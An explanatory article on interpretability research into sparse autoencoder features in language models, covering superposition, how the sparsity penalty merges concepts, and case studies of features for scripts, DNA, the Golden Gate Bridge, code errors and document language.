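# Single features in language models: do they follow one concept or the wider document?

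## What a feature is and what it means for it to follow one concept

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The model turns each piece into a long list of numbers, which its layers then rework one after another. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. Since 2023, many of them have trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few components chosen from thousands. These components are called features. A person or another language model then looks at the text on which a feature is strongest and gives it a short label, such as "Arabic script", "legal text" or "the word *the*".

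These labels range in scale from a word to a subject to the language of an entire document. We start with what the model computes at each position in a text, which helps explain how a single feature could follow any of these.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model assigns to that token before any processing) and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in. What one layer adds stays there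 unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP layers. An MLP layer processes each position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions through several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes a weighted sum of vectors projected from those tokens' streams, and adds a projection of that sum to the current position's stream. A transformer with no layers can use only the current token to predict the next one, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

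The word "the" has the same embedding in the middle of a topology paper as it does in a recipe. A few layers later, attention heads may have added to its vector the information that the text so far is mathematical, that it is in English, and that a definition has just begun. The vector at one position can therefore hold information about the token, the sentence and the document at once. This allows a feature computed from that vector to follow a property of the whole passage up to that point, but not beyond it, because later text has no effect on the vector.

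### Why single neurons make poor units

The neuron, one entry in the hidden vector of an MLP layer, is the obvious unit to label. Labeling neurons works fairly well in some image models, where researchers have found neurons that detect curves and little else, but it works less well in language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one is called monosemantic.

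The individual entries of the residual stream are even more arbitrary. If someone rotated the entire stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, the model would behave exactly as before. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) therefore saw little reason to expect these entries to line up with concepts.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, because an active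 feature makes the features it overlaps with look faintly active too. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates superposition with a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon. A neuron in such a network responds to several features because its direction overlaps with theirs. Bricken and colleagues point to languages as a natural case, since different languages rarely appear in the same text and so rarely interfere. In their model, the neuron that most closely tracks Arabic script responds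 to a mix of non-English languages.

Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons mix concepts. Bricken and colleagues show that mixing can lower a model's loss even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69. When the team trained models whose neurons fired very sparsely, the neurons stayed polysemantic, so the team stopped trying to build models with single-concept neurons and analysed already trained models instead.

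### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts correspond to directions, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector **x** from the model and computes a longer vector **f**, whose entries are the feature activations. It then rebuilds **x** from them:

**f** = ReLU(E(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

**x̂** = D**f** + **b**

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and an activation of zero means the feature is off at that position. E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, and **b** and **c** are learned offsets. Each feature has one row of E, which determines when the feature comes on, and one column of D, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction **x̂**. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call these two operations reading and writing, and note that a feature may carry interpretable information on either side.

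Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a very large set of vectors:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Every decoder column must have length one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) explains that training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the columns longer and the activations smaller. The same paper describes two variants that drop the penalty. TopK keeps only the *k* largest activations at each position. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of positions, so *k* is the average per position and some positions get more features than others.

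Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion vectors from their 512-neuron layer. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, whose vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries.

The loss treats every vector as a separate case and has no term for words, topics or the length of a text. Bricken and colleagues sampled 250 positions from each text and shuffled them among positions from other texts. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that the standard objectives treat the feature activations of different samples as statistically independent. Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder therefore does not reward a feature for staying on through a paragraph. If a feature does stay on, the information must already be in the vector at each of those positions. Some newer designs change this, either by training on averaged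 text or, as in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by learning a separate timescale for each feature.

### How the penalty merges a word with its context

The sparsity penalty has a side effect that bears directly on how much text a feature seems to cover. A small invented example shows it. Suppose activation vectors have only two entries, that the direction (1, 0) stands for "mathematical text" and that (0, 1) stands for the token "the". At a "the" in a mathematics paper the vector is (3, 4). Here are two exact ways to write it:

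| Decomposition | Active features | Sparsity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) | "mathematical text" and "the" | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | "the in mathematics" | 5 |

All three directions have length one and both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is 2λ lower with the merged feature. Merging lowers the loss for any two positive amounts *a* and *b* on perpendicular directions, because *a* + *b* exceeds √(*a*² + *b*²). A merged feature can still lower the loss when its proportions don't exactly match the vector's. The vector (4, 3) needs activations that total 7 on the two separate directions, but 3.75 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.75 × (1, 0) gives the same vector with a total of 5.5.

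The merged feature takes up a place in the dictionary, and the autoencoder still needs some way to represent "the" in a recipe. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that merging is worthwhile when the combination is common enough. Because places are limited, an autoencoder may use one for a frequent combination and leave out a rare concept altogether. Till uses the example above, "the" in mathematical prose, and suspects that the same mechanism causes feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones.

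Toy experiments, in which the researcher knows the right answer, give some idea of how much this happens in practice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built data from four perpendicular features, one present in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each of them perfectly. The common feature occurred with any given rare one in only about one sample in eighty, so a merged direction would have had little use. When one of the rare features occurred only alongside the common one, the autoencoder merged their two directions in one unit, and the unit for the common feature stopped firing whenever that rare feature was present. The penalty therefore leads the autoencoder to merge features that regularly occur together, and "the" occurs regularly in mathematics papers.

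In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues (2024) almost always got merged pairs from data in which features always came in pairs. A commenter objected that in one of their two datasets the paired features also had identical strengths, so it was at least as reasonable to treat the pair as the real unit. Anders accepted the point, which also applies to the (3, 4) example. If "the" and "mathematical text" only ever occurred together, in a fixed ratio, the vectors would give no reason to prefer two directions over one. We can distinguish the two features only by using texts that contain one without the other.

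Autoencoders trained without an L1 penalty can also mix correlated features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that BatchTopK autoencoders do this when they have too few active features and, in a different way, when they have too many. It also reports that most commonly used autoencoders have too few.

Still, the arithmetic describes the lowest-loss solution, which training may never reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, packed 256 known features into 64 dimensions, linked some of them in parent-child pairs, and trained 200 autoencoders with the plain L1 penalty. None recovered the full set of features, and none merged a pair by the study's strict criterion. They reconstructed the vectors almost perfectly, but used 10 to 28 times as much feature activity as the data contained. The setting was far more crowded than Chanin's four features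 in 50 dimensions, and the autoencoders lacked several refinements that practitioners normally add, so it is hard to say how much of this applies to real models. The result is still a good reason to treat the (3, 4) example as showing only which way the loss pushes.

Alternatively, the language model may have done the merging itself. A model with separate directions for "the" and "physics" could only add two sets of predictions, words that follow "the" and words that occur in physics. A dedicated direction for "the in physics" allows sharper predictions. Bricken and colleagues thought this probably happens to some extent. So we can't tell from the label "the in mathematics" alone whether the language model or the autoencoder combined the two concepts.

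### Number of concepts and length of text

It is easy to assume that a feature active over long stretches of text must be vague or mixed, and that one active on a single symbol must be clean. These are separate matters. How many concepts a feature follows is one question, and over how much text each concept extends is another. Every combination occurs in the small models that Bricken and Cunningham and their colleagues studied:

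| | Each concept covers a word or symbol | Each concept covers a long stretch of text |
|---|---|---|
| **One concept** | A feature that is on almost only at apostrophes | A feature that is on through strings of DNA letters |
| **Several unrelated concepts** | A feature for the number 5 that also comes on, more weakly, for personal names and some nouns | The neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean |

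The bottom-left entry relies on a GPT-4-written description that predicted the feature's activations only moderately well. The other three entries have stronger evidence. A token-level feature, such as the one for apostrophes, responds to particular words or symbols wherever they occur. A document-level feature follows a property of a whole passage or document. It can still be fully monosemantic, because a property such as "this text is in Korean" is one concept regardless of the text's length.

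Token-in-context features, such as "the in mathematics", fit the table awkwardly because they activate on one token, but depending on the surrounding passage. They are very common. One of the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. Such a feature is not polysemantic in the way the citation neuron is. It needs both the word and the setting, whereas any one of four kinds of text can activate the citation neuron. This difference is often unclear from the labels because people write "and" in both cases.

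What counts as *one* concept is partly a matter of choice. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It leans towards the last, with the caveat that this definition is slightly circular. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a "red triangle" feature as a failure to find "red" and "triangle". But the single word "Einstein" is still a good description for a person who wants to know when the Einstein feature is on. Bricken and colleagues use a practical standard of this kind, counting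 a feature as interpretable if some description of when it activates stays accurate across varied text.

### Specificity, sensitivity and what a label promises

Two measures make that standard exact. Specificity, usually called precision in machine learning, is how often the concept is present when the feature is on. Sensitivity, usually called recall, is how often the feature is on when the concept is present. (In medical statistics, "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.) Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity, because a feature that comes on only for one rare kind of text cannot be polysemantic in the usual way.

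Sensitivity depends heavily on whether we count documents or tokens. If one of ten 1,000-token documents is a lease, and a feature activates on 20 tokens, all in the lease, then its specificity for "legal text" is 100%. Its sensitivity is also 100% if we count documents, because it activates in the only legal one, but 2% if we count tokens. The feature might track the document's type but activate only at certain words, or it might simply respond to the words "tenant" and "hereinafter". The label "legal text" covers both possibilities, and these scores can't distinguish between them.

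The difference matters to anyone who relies on the label. Suppose a company uses that feature to find legal documents in an archive. If the feature responds only to a handful of words, it will pick up a courtroom novel and miss a contract written in plain English. If it is polysemantic, the results will include documents that have nothing to do with law.

Chanin and colleagues found a failure of this sort in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One feature looked like a detector for words that start with S and scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but it did not activate on the word "short". A narrower feature for "short" carried the information instead. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that narrower feature, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer. Someone reading the first feature's label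 would not have expected this gap. Chanin and colleagues worry most about features that people might use to watch for bias or deception, where an unnoticed miss could do harm.

A label can also correctly describe when a feature activates and still mislead someone who wants to change the model's behaviour. Most labels are based on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Liu and Deng point out that this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show how the model's behaviour would change if the feature were switched off.

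## Detailed case studies of single features

A case study tests how a single feature behaves on text beyond the examples that activate it most strongly, and whether the model uses it. Bricken and colleagues set the standard in 2023 with studies of four features: Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. For each, they measured specificity and sensitivity, tested the feature's effect on the model's predictions, checked that it was not just a copy of one neuron, and looked for a counterpart in a second model.

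The four features come from a dictionary of 4,096 features trained on the hidden vector inside the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. Most later work uses the residual stream instead. The model has only one attention layer to gather context, so its features are unlikely to be very abstract. But the MLP layer's output goes almost directly to the predictions, which makes a feature's effects unusually easy to trace.

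### A proxy for "this text is in Arabic script"

Measuring specificity requires some way to tell, at millions of tokens, whether the concept is really there. Bricken and colleagues wrote a simple formula for each concept, which they call a proxy:

log [ P(*s* | Arabic script) / P(*s*) ]

Here *s* is a short string that ends at the token in question. The score is positive if the string is more likely in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. The team calculated P(*s*) by multiplying the overall frequencies of the string's tokens.

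For a script, Bayes' rule turns the ratio into P(Arabic | *s*) / P(Arabic). The numerator is easy to estimate because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic characters in their own blocks. The team set it to 1 if every character in the string came from those blocks and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. With that figure for P(Arabic), an all-Arabic string scores ln(1/0.0013), about 6.6, and a string with one Latin letter in it scores about −16.4. The team scored several strings ending at each token and kept the highest score, so an Arabic word still counts when English comes before it.

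DNA and base64 have no Unicode blocks of their own, so the team treated them as random characters. Each DNA letter (A, T, C or G) has a probability of ¼, so a six-letter string has a probability of about 0.00024. If the string consists of two tokens that each make up a millionth of the dataset, P(*s*) is 10⁻¹², and the string is over 200 million times more likely as DNA than as ordinary text. For DNA, the team always scored at least two tokens together, because "CAT" alone could refer to the animal.

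### How closely the features followed their proxies

Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens that activate the Arabic feature. This share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic in the data, but three in four of the weakest activations are still on other tokens.

Sensitivity is lower. The feature misses the common prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), which activates a different Arabic feature. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature usually activates only on the second. Bricken and colleagues captured both kinds of error in one number by computing the correlation between the feature and the proxy. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and searched its dictionary for the most similar feature.

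| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Correlation with its counterpart in the second model | Where feature and proxy disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | The proxy misses DNA written with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other features cover "al-" and the first half of split characters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another feature covers the first half of split characters, and the proxy treats spaces and punctuation as non-Hebrew |
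| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | The proxy also accepts other strings of letters and digits |

A feature can correlate poorly with its proxy because the proxy is too broad. The base64 proxy gives a high score to hexadecimal strings, which programmers use to write numbers, because the digits and letters A to F all belong to the base64 alphabet and such strings are rare in ordinary prose. The model has a separate feature for hexadecimal, and the base64 feature correctly stays off. Bricken and colleagues think the proxy's breadth explains most of the low correlation. The base64 feature also skips single digits inside base64 strings, which a sibling feature covers.

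For DNA, the team looked at random examples where the feature and the proxy disagreed. In all but two, the feature did indicate DNA, but in a form the proxy could not detect, such as "TGG AGT" with a space. The correlation of 0.8 therefore probably understates how well the feature tracks DNA.

These results are good evidence that each feature follows one concept, but weaker evidence of how much text the concept covers. The characters of an Arabic token usually identify the script, so a feature that reads only the current token could score as well as one that follows the whole passage. The Arabic feature follows a script rather than a language, since it also activates on Farsi and Urdu. The DNA feature shows clearer signs of using context. It is sometimes inactive for the first few tokens of a sequence, and it activates on the notation "5'-", which contains no DNA letters but often introduces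 them.

The team searched for neurons with Arabic text among their 20 strongest examples and found just one, with only one Arabic example among its 20. The feature's direction spreads across many neurons, including 27 with weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value, so someone labeling this model neuron by neuron would not have found the Arabic feature.

### Logit weights, ablation and pinned sampling

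Bricken and colleagues ran three tests to find out whether the features affect the model's predictions. A feature might track Arabic perfectly and have no such effect, because the autoencoder learns from patterns in the activation vectors, and some of those patterns may only reflect the data.

They began with logit weights. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, a feature adds to these scores almost in proportion to its activation, and the only approximation comes from layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Multiplying the feature's direction by the matrices between the MLP layer and the output therefore gives its logit weights, which show which tokens it makes more likely. For the Arabic feature, most tokens have weights near zero, and a small, separate group with much higher weights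 consists of Arabic characters and fragments of them.

A large logit weight can mislead because it has no practical effect if the feature's activations are tiny or other parts of the model have already ruled the token out. For example, one feature activates on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citation codes. It exists in both of the team's models, and the two versions have an activation correlation of 0.98, yet their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both versions strongly predict the full stop that comes next. Their weights for all other tokens are essentially noise, which training does not correct because those tokens were never likely there, so only the outliers in a list of logit weights are worth reading.

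Ablation measures how a feature affects the model's predictions on real text. The team ran a passage through the model up to the MLP layer, computed the feature's activation at each token, subtracted the feature's direction scaled by that activation, and ran the rest of the model. In one short passage where the Arabic feature was active throughout, removing it made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop, which many scripts share. The effect was larger where the feature was more active. Removing the DNA feature at "5'-" made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

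For pinned sampling, the team prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, a sequence it would normally continue. They held one feature at the highest value they had seen in the data while the model wrote, and the text matched the feature's label.

The three tests are informative because the autoencoder is trained only on vectors from inside the MLP layer, not on the model's output, so nothing in its training forces the Arabic feature to promote Arabic tokens. The results of all three match the label, which would be a strange coincidence if the feature were only a pattern in the data.

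### Detectors and actions

Bricken and colleagues suggest reading every feature in a one-layer model both as a detector of certain text and as an action that makes certain tokens more likely. The second reading can explain activations that look like mistakes under the first. For example, their feature for "the" in mathematical prose also activates on adjectives such as "special" and on "this", which a label about the word "the" can't explain. The feature promotes words like "denominator" and "latter", so its action is to predict a mathematical noun phrase, and noun phrases follow "special" and "this" too.

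This makes it harder to say what counts as one concept, because the feature detects what look like two concepts but its effect on the output has a single purpose. The apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues found in a small Pythia model raises a similar question. It activates almost only on apostrophes, though not on every apostrophe, and removing it lowers the prediction of "s" more than that of any other token. "Apostrophe followed by *s*" may describe it better than "apostrophe".

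A feature can stay on for a long stretch even if it affects only the next token each time. The base64 feature in the team's smallest dictionary promotes tokens such as "Qg" and "zA". If the model writes one of these, the feature comes on again and promotes more such tokens. A feature that stays on through a generated passage might therefore be acting one token at a time, without holding any summary of the passage.

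In deeper models, a feature's effect on the output is harder to determine. A feature halfway through the network adds its direction to the residual stream, and the remaining layers can transform the result in many ways before it reaches the output. Logit weights capture only the feature's direct effect, so researchers rely more on interventions.

### The step to a production model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.

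Character-based proxies don't work for concepts like neuroscience, which have no alphabet of their own. The team instead had another model, Claude 3 Opus, read the text around an activation and rate how well the feature's label fitted it:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature |
| 2 | The label fits that text loosely, or fits something near it |
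| 1 | The label is only vaguely related, or fits a more distant part of the passage |
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |

Opus rated roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The team also checked some of the ratings by hand.

The scale gives higher scores to labels that fit the words where a feature is on than to labels that fit only the wider document. For example, a feature might follow the topic of a whole article about bridges but come on at its commas. Its label would fit the article, yet it could earn a 1 or a 2 because the commas themselves have nothing to do with bridges. A 1 or a 2 can therefore mean either that the label is wrong, or that it is right about the document and the feature is on at an unremarkable word. A 0 is clearer because it means that the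 label doesn't fit the passage at all.

For all four features, the ratings were consistently high at strong activations and lower at weaker ones. The Golden Gate feature activates weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. A weak activation may represent low confidence or a loose association. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or overlap between directions may be adding noise. The label may also be slightly wrong.

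How much the weak activations matter is disputed. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted soon afterwards, argues that naming features after their top examples gives a false sense of security. Judging by eye from the published graph, its author estimates that the Golden Gate label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations, and that Opus would rate the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. The Arabic feature's label fits much better, since 81% of all its activations, including weak ones, fall on Arabic script.

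A commenter replied that activations should count in proportion to their size, because removing small ones hurts the model's predictions less. Templeton and colleagues similarly say that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. Whether small activations matter depends on the use. Someone studying what a feature mainly contributes to the model can reasonably ignore them, but they matter for an alarm that should sound whenever the feature is on, which is the critique's example. Raising the alarm's threshold would remove false positives but also make it miss real cases.

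The claim that strong activations matter most is also less secure in a deep model. Templeton and colleagues compared activation with the effect of ablation across the features active on two prompts, and found a correlation of only 0.12. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, ranked 70th by activation strength and the one for California ranked 97th, but both were among the five whose removal most affected the answer "Sacramento". These results show that a weakly active feature can matter more than a strongly active one, but because they compare different features, they don't show that the weak activations of any one feature are important.

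### One concept in several languages and settings

Sensitivity was harder to measure in Claude 3 Sonnet, because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. In one small check, the team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The Golden Gate feature had the highest average activation of all features on every sentence. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. No token-level feature could respond this way. But the check covers only a handful of encyclopedia sentences, all entirely about the bridge, so it can't show whether the feature responds to a mention of the bridge or to a passage about it.

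A single word can activate features of very different breadth. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features in the largest dictionary were those for:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in multiple languages
- words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- "Bridge" as part of the name of a particular bridge, again across languages
- names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu

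The dictionary has separate features for the word, the phrase and the subject, so it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as "the" feature for this word.

The most careful case study in the paper concerns a feature for errors in code. The feature activated on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program, which was consistent with several labels, so the team tested these in turn. It also activated on the same mistake in C and Scheme, which showed that it was not specific to Python. It did not activate on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. Nor was it limited to typos in code, since it responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. The label "errors in code" fit all these results, though the team suspects that many other features cover particular kinds of error. Most of the code features they examined were narrower, and activated in Python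 and Java but not in more distant languages such as Haskell.

Another feature's activation on a token depends on a definition several lines earlier. The feature activates on the name of a function, such as "bar", if the program has defined that function to add numbers, but does not activate on the same name if the function multiplies. It also activates if "bar" only calls a second function that does the adding.

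The team tested the effects of these features by clamping them, or fixing each feature's activation at a chosen value for every token. With the error feature at three times its maximum, the model reported an error in correct code. At minus five times the maximum, it responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the bug. With the addition feature at five times its maximum, the model answered 3 when a program multiplied 1 by 2. With the Golden Gate feature at ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

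These results are striking, but the settings were extreme. Bricken and colleagues clamped their features at the highest value they had observed, and Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to exceed the observed range to get interesting behaviour. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together and they were changing only one. Clamping shows what the model does when a direction is far stronger than usual, so it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength, where ablation is the better test.

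### What studies from 2025 and 2026 added

Later work has re-examined languages, the subject of two of the original case studies, using larger models and better comparisons. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied the residual streams of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They used the same sentences in ten languages, so the meaning stayed constant while the language changed. They scored each feature for a given language by its mean activation in that language minus its average over the others. In most languages, one feature scored well above the rest.

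The team then tested whether such a feature responds to the word itself or to the language around it. They took sentences that end in a noun and replaced the noun with its translation in another language. After a Spanish beginning, the Spanish feature was more active on French and Korean nouns than when those nouns appeared alone, and the French and Korean features were less active. The Spanish feature was still stronger on Spanish nouns. Both the word and its surroundings therefore affect the feature, and the surroundings have more influence in deeper layers. The original Arabic test could not have revealed this, because its proxy used only characters.

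Deng and colleagues also removed the top two features for each language and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Prediction worsened mostly in the target language. Two findings suggest that features and languages don't always match one to one. In some layers, removing two French features together harmed the prediction of French text more than the two separate removals combined. And in six layers of the smaller Gemma model, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, so it isn't specific to French.

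Their method of removal differs from the one Bricken and colleagues used. It deletes everything in the activation vector that lies along the feature's direction:

**x**′ = **x** − **d**(**d** · **x**)

where **d** is the direction, scaled to length one. Bricken and colleagues subtracted only the feature's own activation times its direction, which changes nothing where the feature is off. The newer method also removes whatever other features contribute along that direction. Some of the damage may therefore belong to the feature's neighbours.

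*LangFIR* (2026) used the same kind of removal in Llama 3.1 8B, with two features per language, and again found substantial harm only to the target language. But removing the English features changed almost nothing in most layers, possibly because the model's handling of English is closely tied to its general concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified language features outside the residual stream too, in the outputs of MLP layers, and found that activating them can shift a model's writing towards the chosen language. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a model answering an English prompt slipped into Chinese. The researchers found a Chinese-language feature among the most active ones, suppressed it, and got an English answer. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often suppression works.

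Serbian separates meaning from spelling more cleanly than any of these, because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, gave Gemma 3 models the same 30 sentences in both alphabets, which share no tokens, and compared the features active at the final token. Karne divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This ratio averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in two alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. If the two sets are the same size, they share about 73% of their features at 0.58 and about 44% at 0.28. For matching sentences, the ratio rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

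Most of the active features in these models therefore don't depend on the alphabet, unlike the Arabic-script feature of the one-layer model. But Karne compared whole sets of features without identifying individual ones, so the shared features could represent the sentence's meaning, the Serbian language or something more general. The 44% overlap between unrelated sentences suggests that much of the overlap between alphabets has little to do with meaning. Karne also ran no ablations, so it is unknown whether the shared features help the model understand both alphabets.

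The early case studies also lacked a comparison with other features, so removing any equally active feature might have changed the model's behaviour in the same way. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested this in Llama 3.3 70B with 26 features linked to self-correction, where the model breaks off an answer that has gone wrong and starts again. Removing these features made self-correction much rarer, while removing 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly did not reduce it. This is evidence that the 26 features as a set play a specific role in self-correction, but it doesn't show what any single one contributes.

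### From existence to frequency

One good example is enough to show that a kind of feature exists. The Arabic feature shows that an autoencoder can isolate a concept that no single neuron represents. The Golden Gate feature shows that a feature can respond to the same subject in several alphabets, and the addition feature shows that a feature can depend on text many tokens earlier.

Case studies cannot show how common these features are, however many there are, because researchers do not choose their examples at random. Bricken and colleagues say that they picked features that were easy to analyse, and that it would be hard to write a simple proxy for something like text about fantasy games. Their four features make up about 0.1% of the dictionary, and all four concepts have a recognisable set of characters. Templeton and colleagues chose their four for having straightforward interpretations,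 and Deng and colleagues took theirs from the top of a ranking. To estimate frequency, researchers need random samples, such as the sample Bricken and colleagues had an annotator rate blind.

A convincing feature for one concept is weak evidence that related concepts have features too. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of them in the dictionary of 34 million features.

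## Features that follow a whole passage or document

The case studies started from a concept and tested one feature for it. To find units that follow a whole document, researchers usually start from texts whose language, source or genre they already know, and record which units respond throughout. They did this with single neurons before sparse autoencoders became common.

### Context neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that indicate what kind of text the model is reading. Their texts included European Parliament documents in several languages, source code from GitHub, and documents from each part of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They averaged each neuron's activation over a whole text and trained a classifier to recognise the text's category from one neuron's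 average alone. They called the neurons that did this well context neurons, and found one for French, one for the programming language Go, and one for US patents.

Gurnee and colleagues also recorded activations token by token, because a high average on French text could come from a neuron that responds only to French nouns. They found that the neurons were active across the tokens of their context in general. For example, many programming languages use the keyword "return", but the Go neuron activates on it only in Go code. The researchers suggest that one function of such neurons is to distinguish identical tokens in different kinds of text.

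They had expected to find neurons like these. Interference from overlapping features does little harm if a feature matters only occasionally, but the language of a text matters at nearly every token, so it may be worth dedicating a neuron to it. Setting a single context neuron to zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, the increase was 0.2%. The larger model presumably represents French in other ways too.

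Many of the code neurons switch off inside code comments, which suggests that they follow the kind of text around them rather than the type of file. The French neuron also activates on French names in text that isn't French, so it responds partly to individual words. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic but say this is extremely hard to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something so rare that no random sample contains it.

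*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) examines a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that separates German from English with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.97. Fixing the neuron at its average value on English text raised loss on German text by more than 10%. The neuron directly makes common German tokens more likely, and neurons in later layers complete common German three-token sequences only when it is on.

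To test these sequences in isolation, the team placed each one after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German ones. The model still relied on the German neuron to complete them, so a random mix of common German words is apparently enough to activate it, even without grammar or meaning. The team also found 229 neurons that identified German with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most had no noticeable effect on the model's predictions when removed one at a time, so a neuron can track a document's language accurately without the model depending on it.

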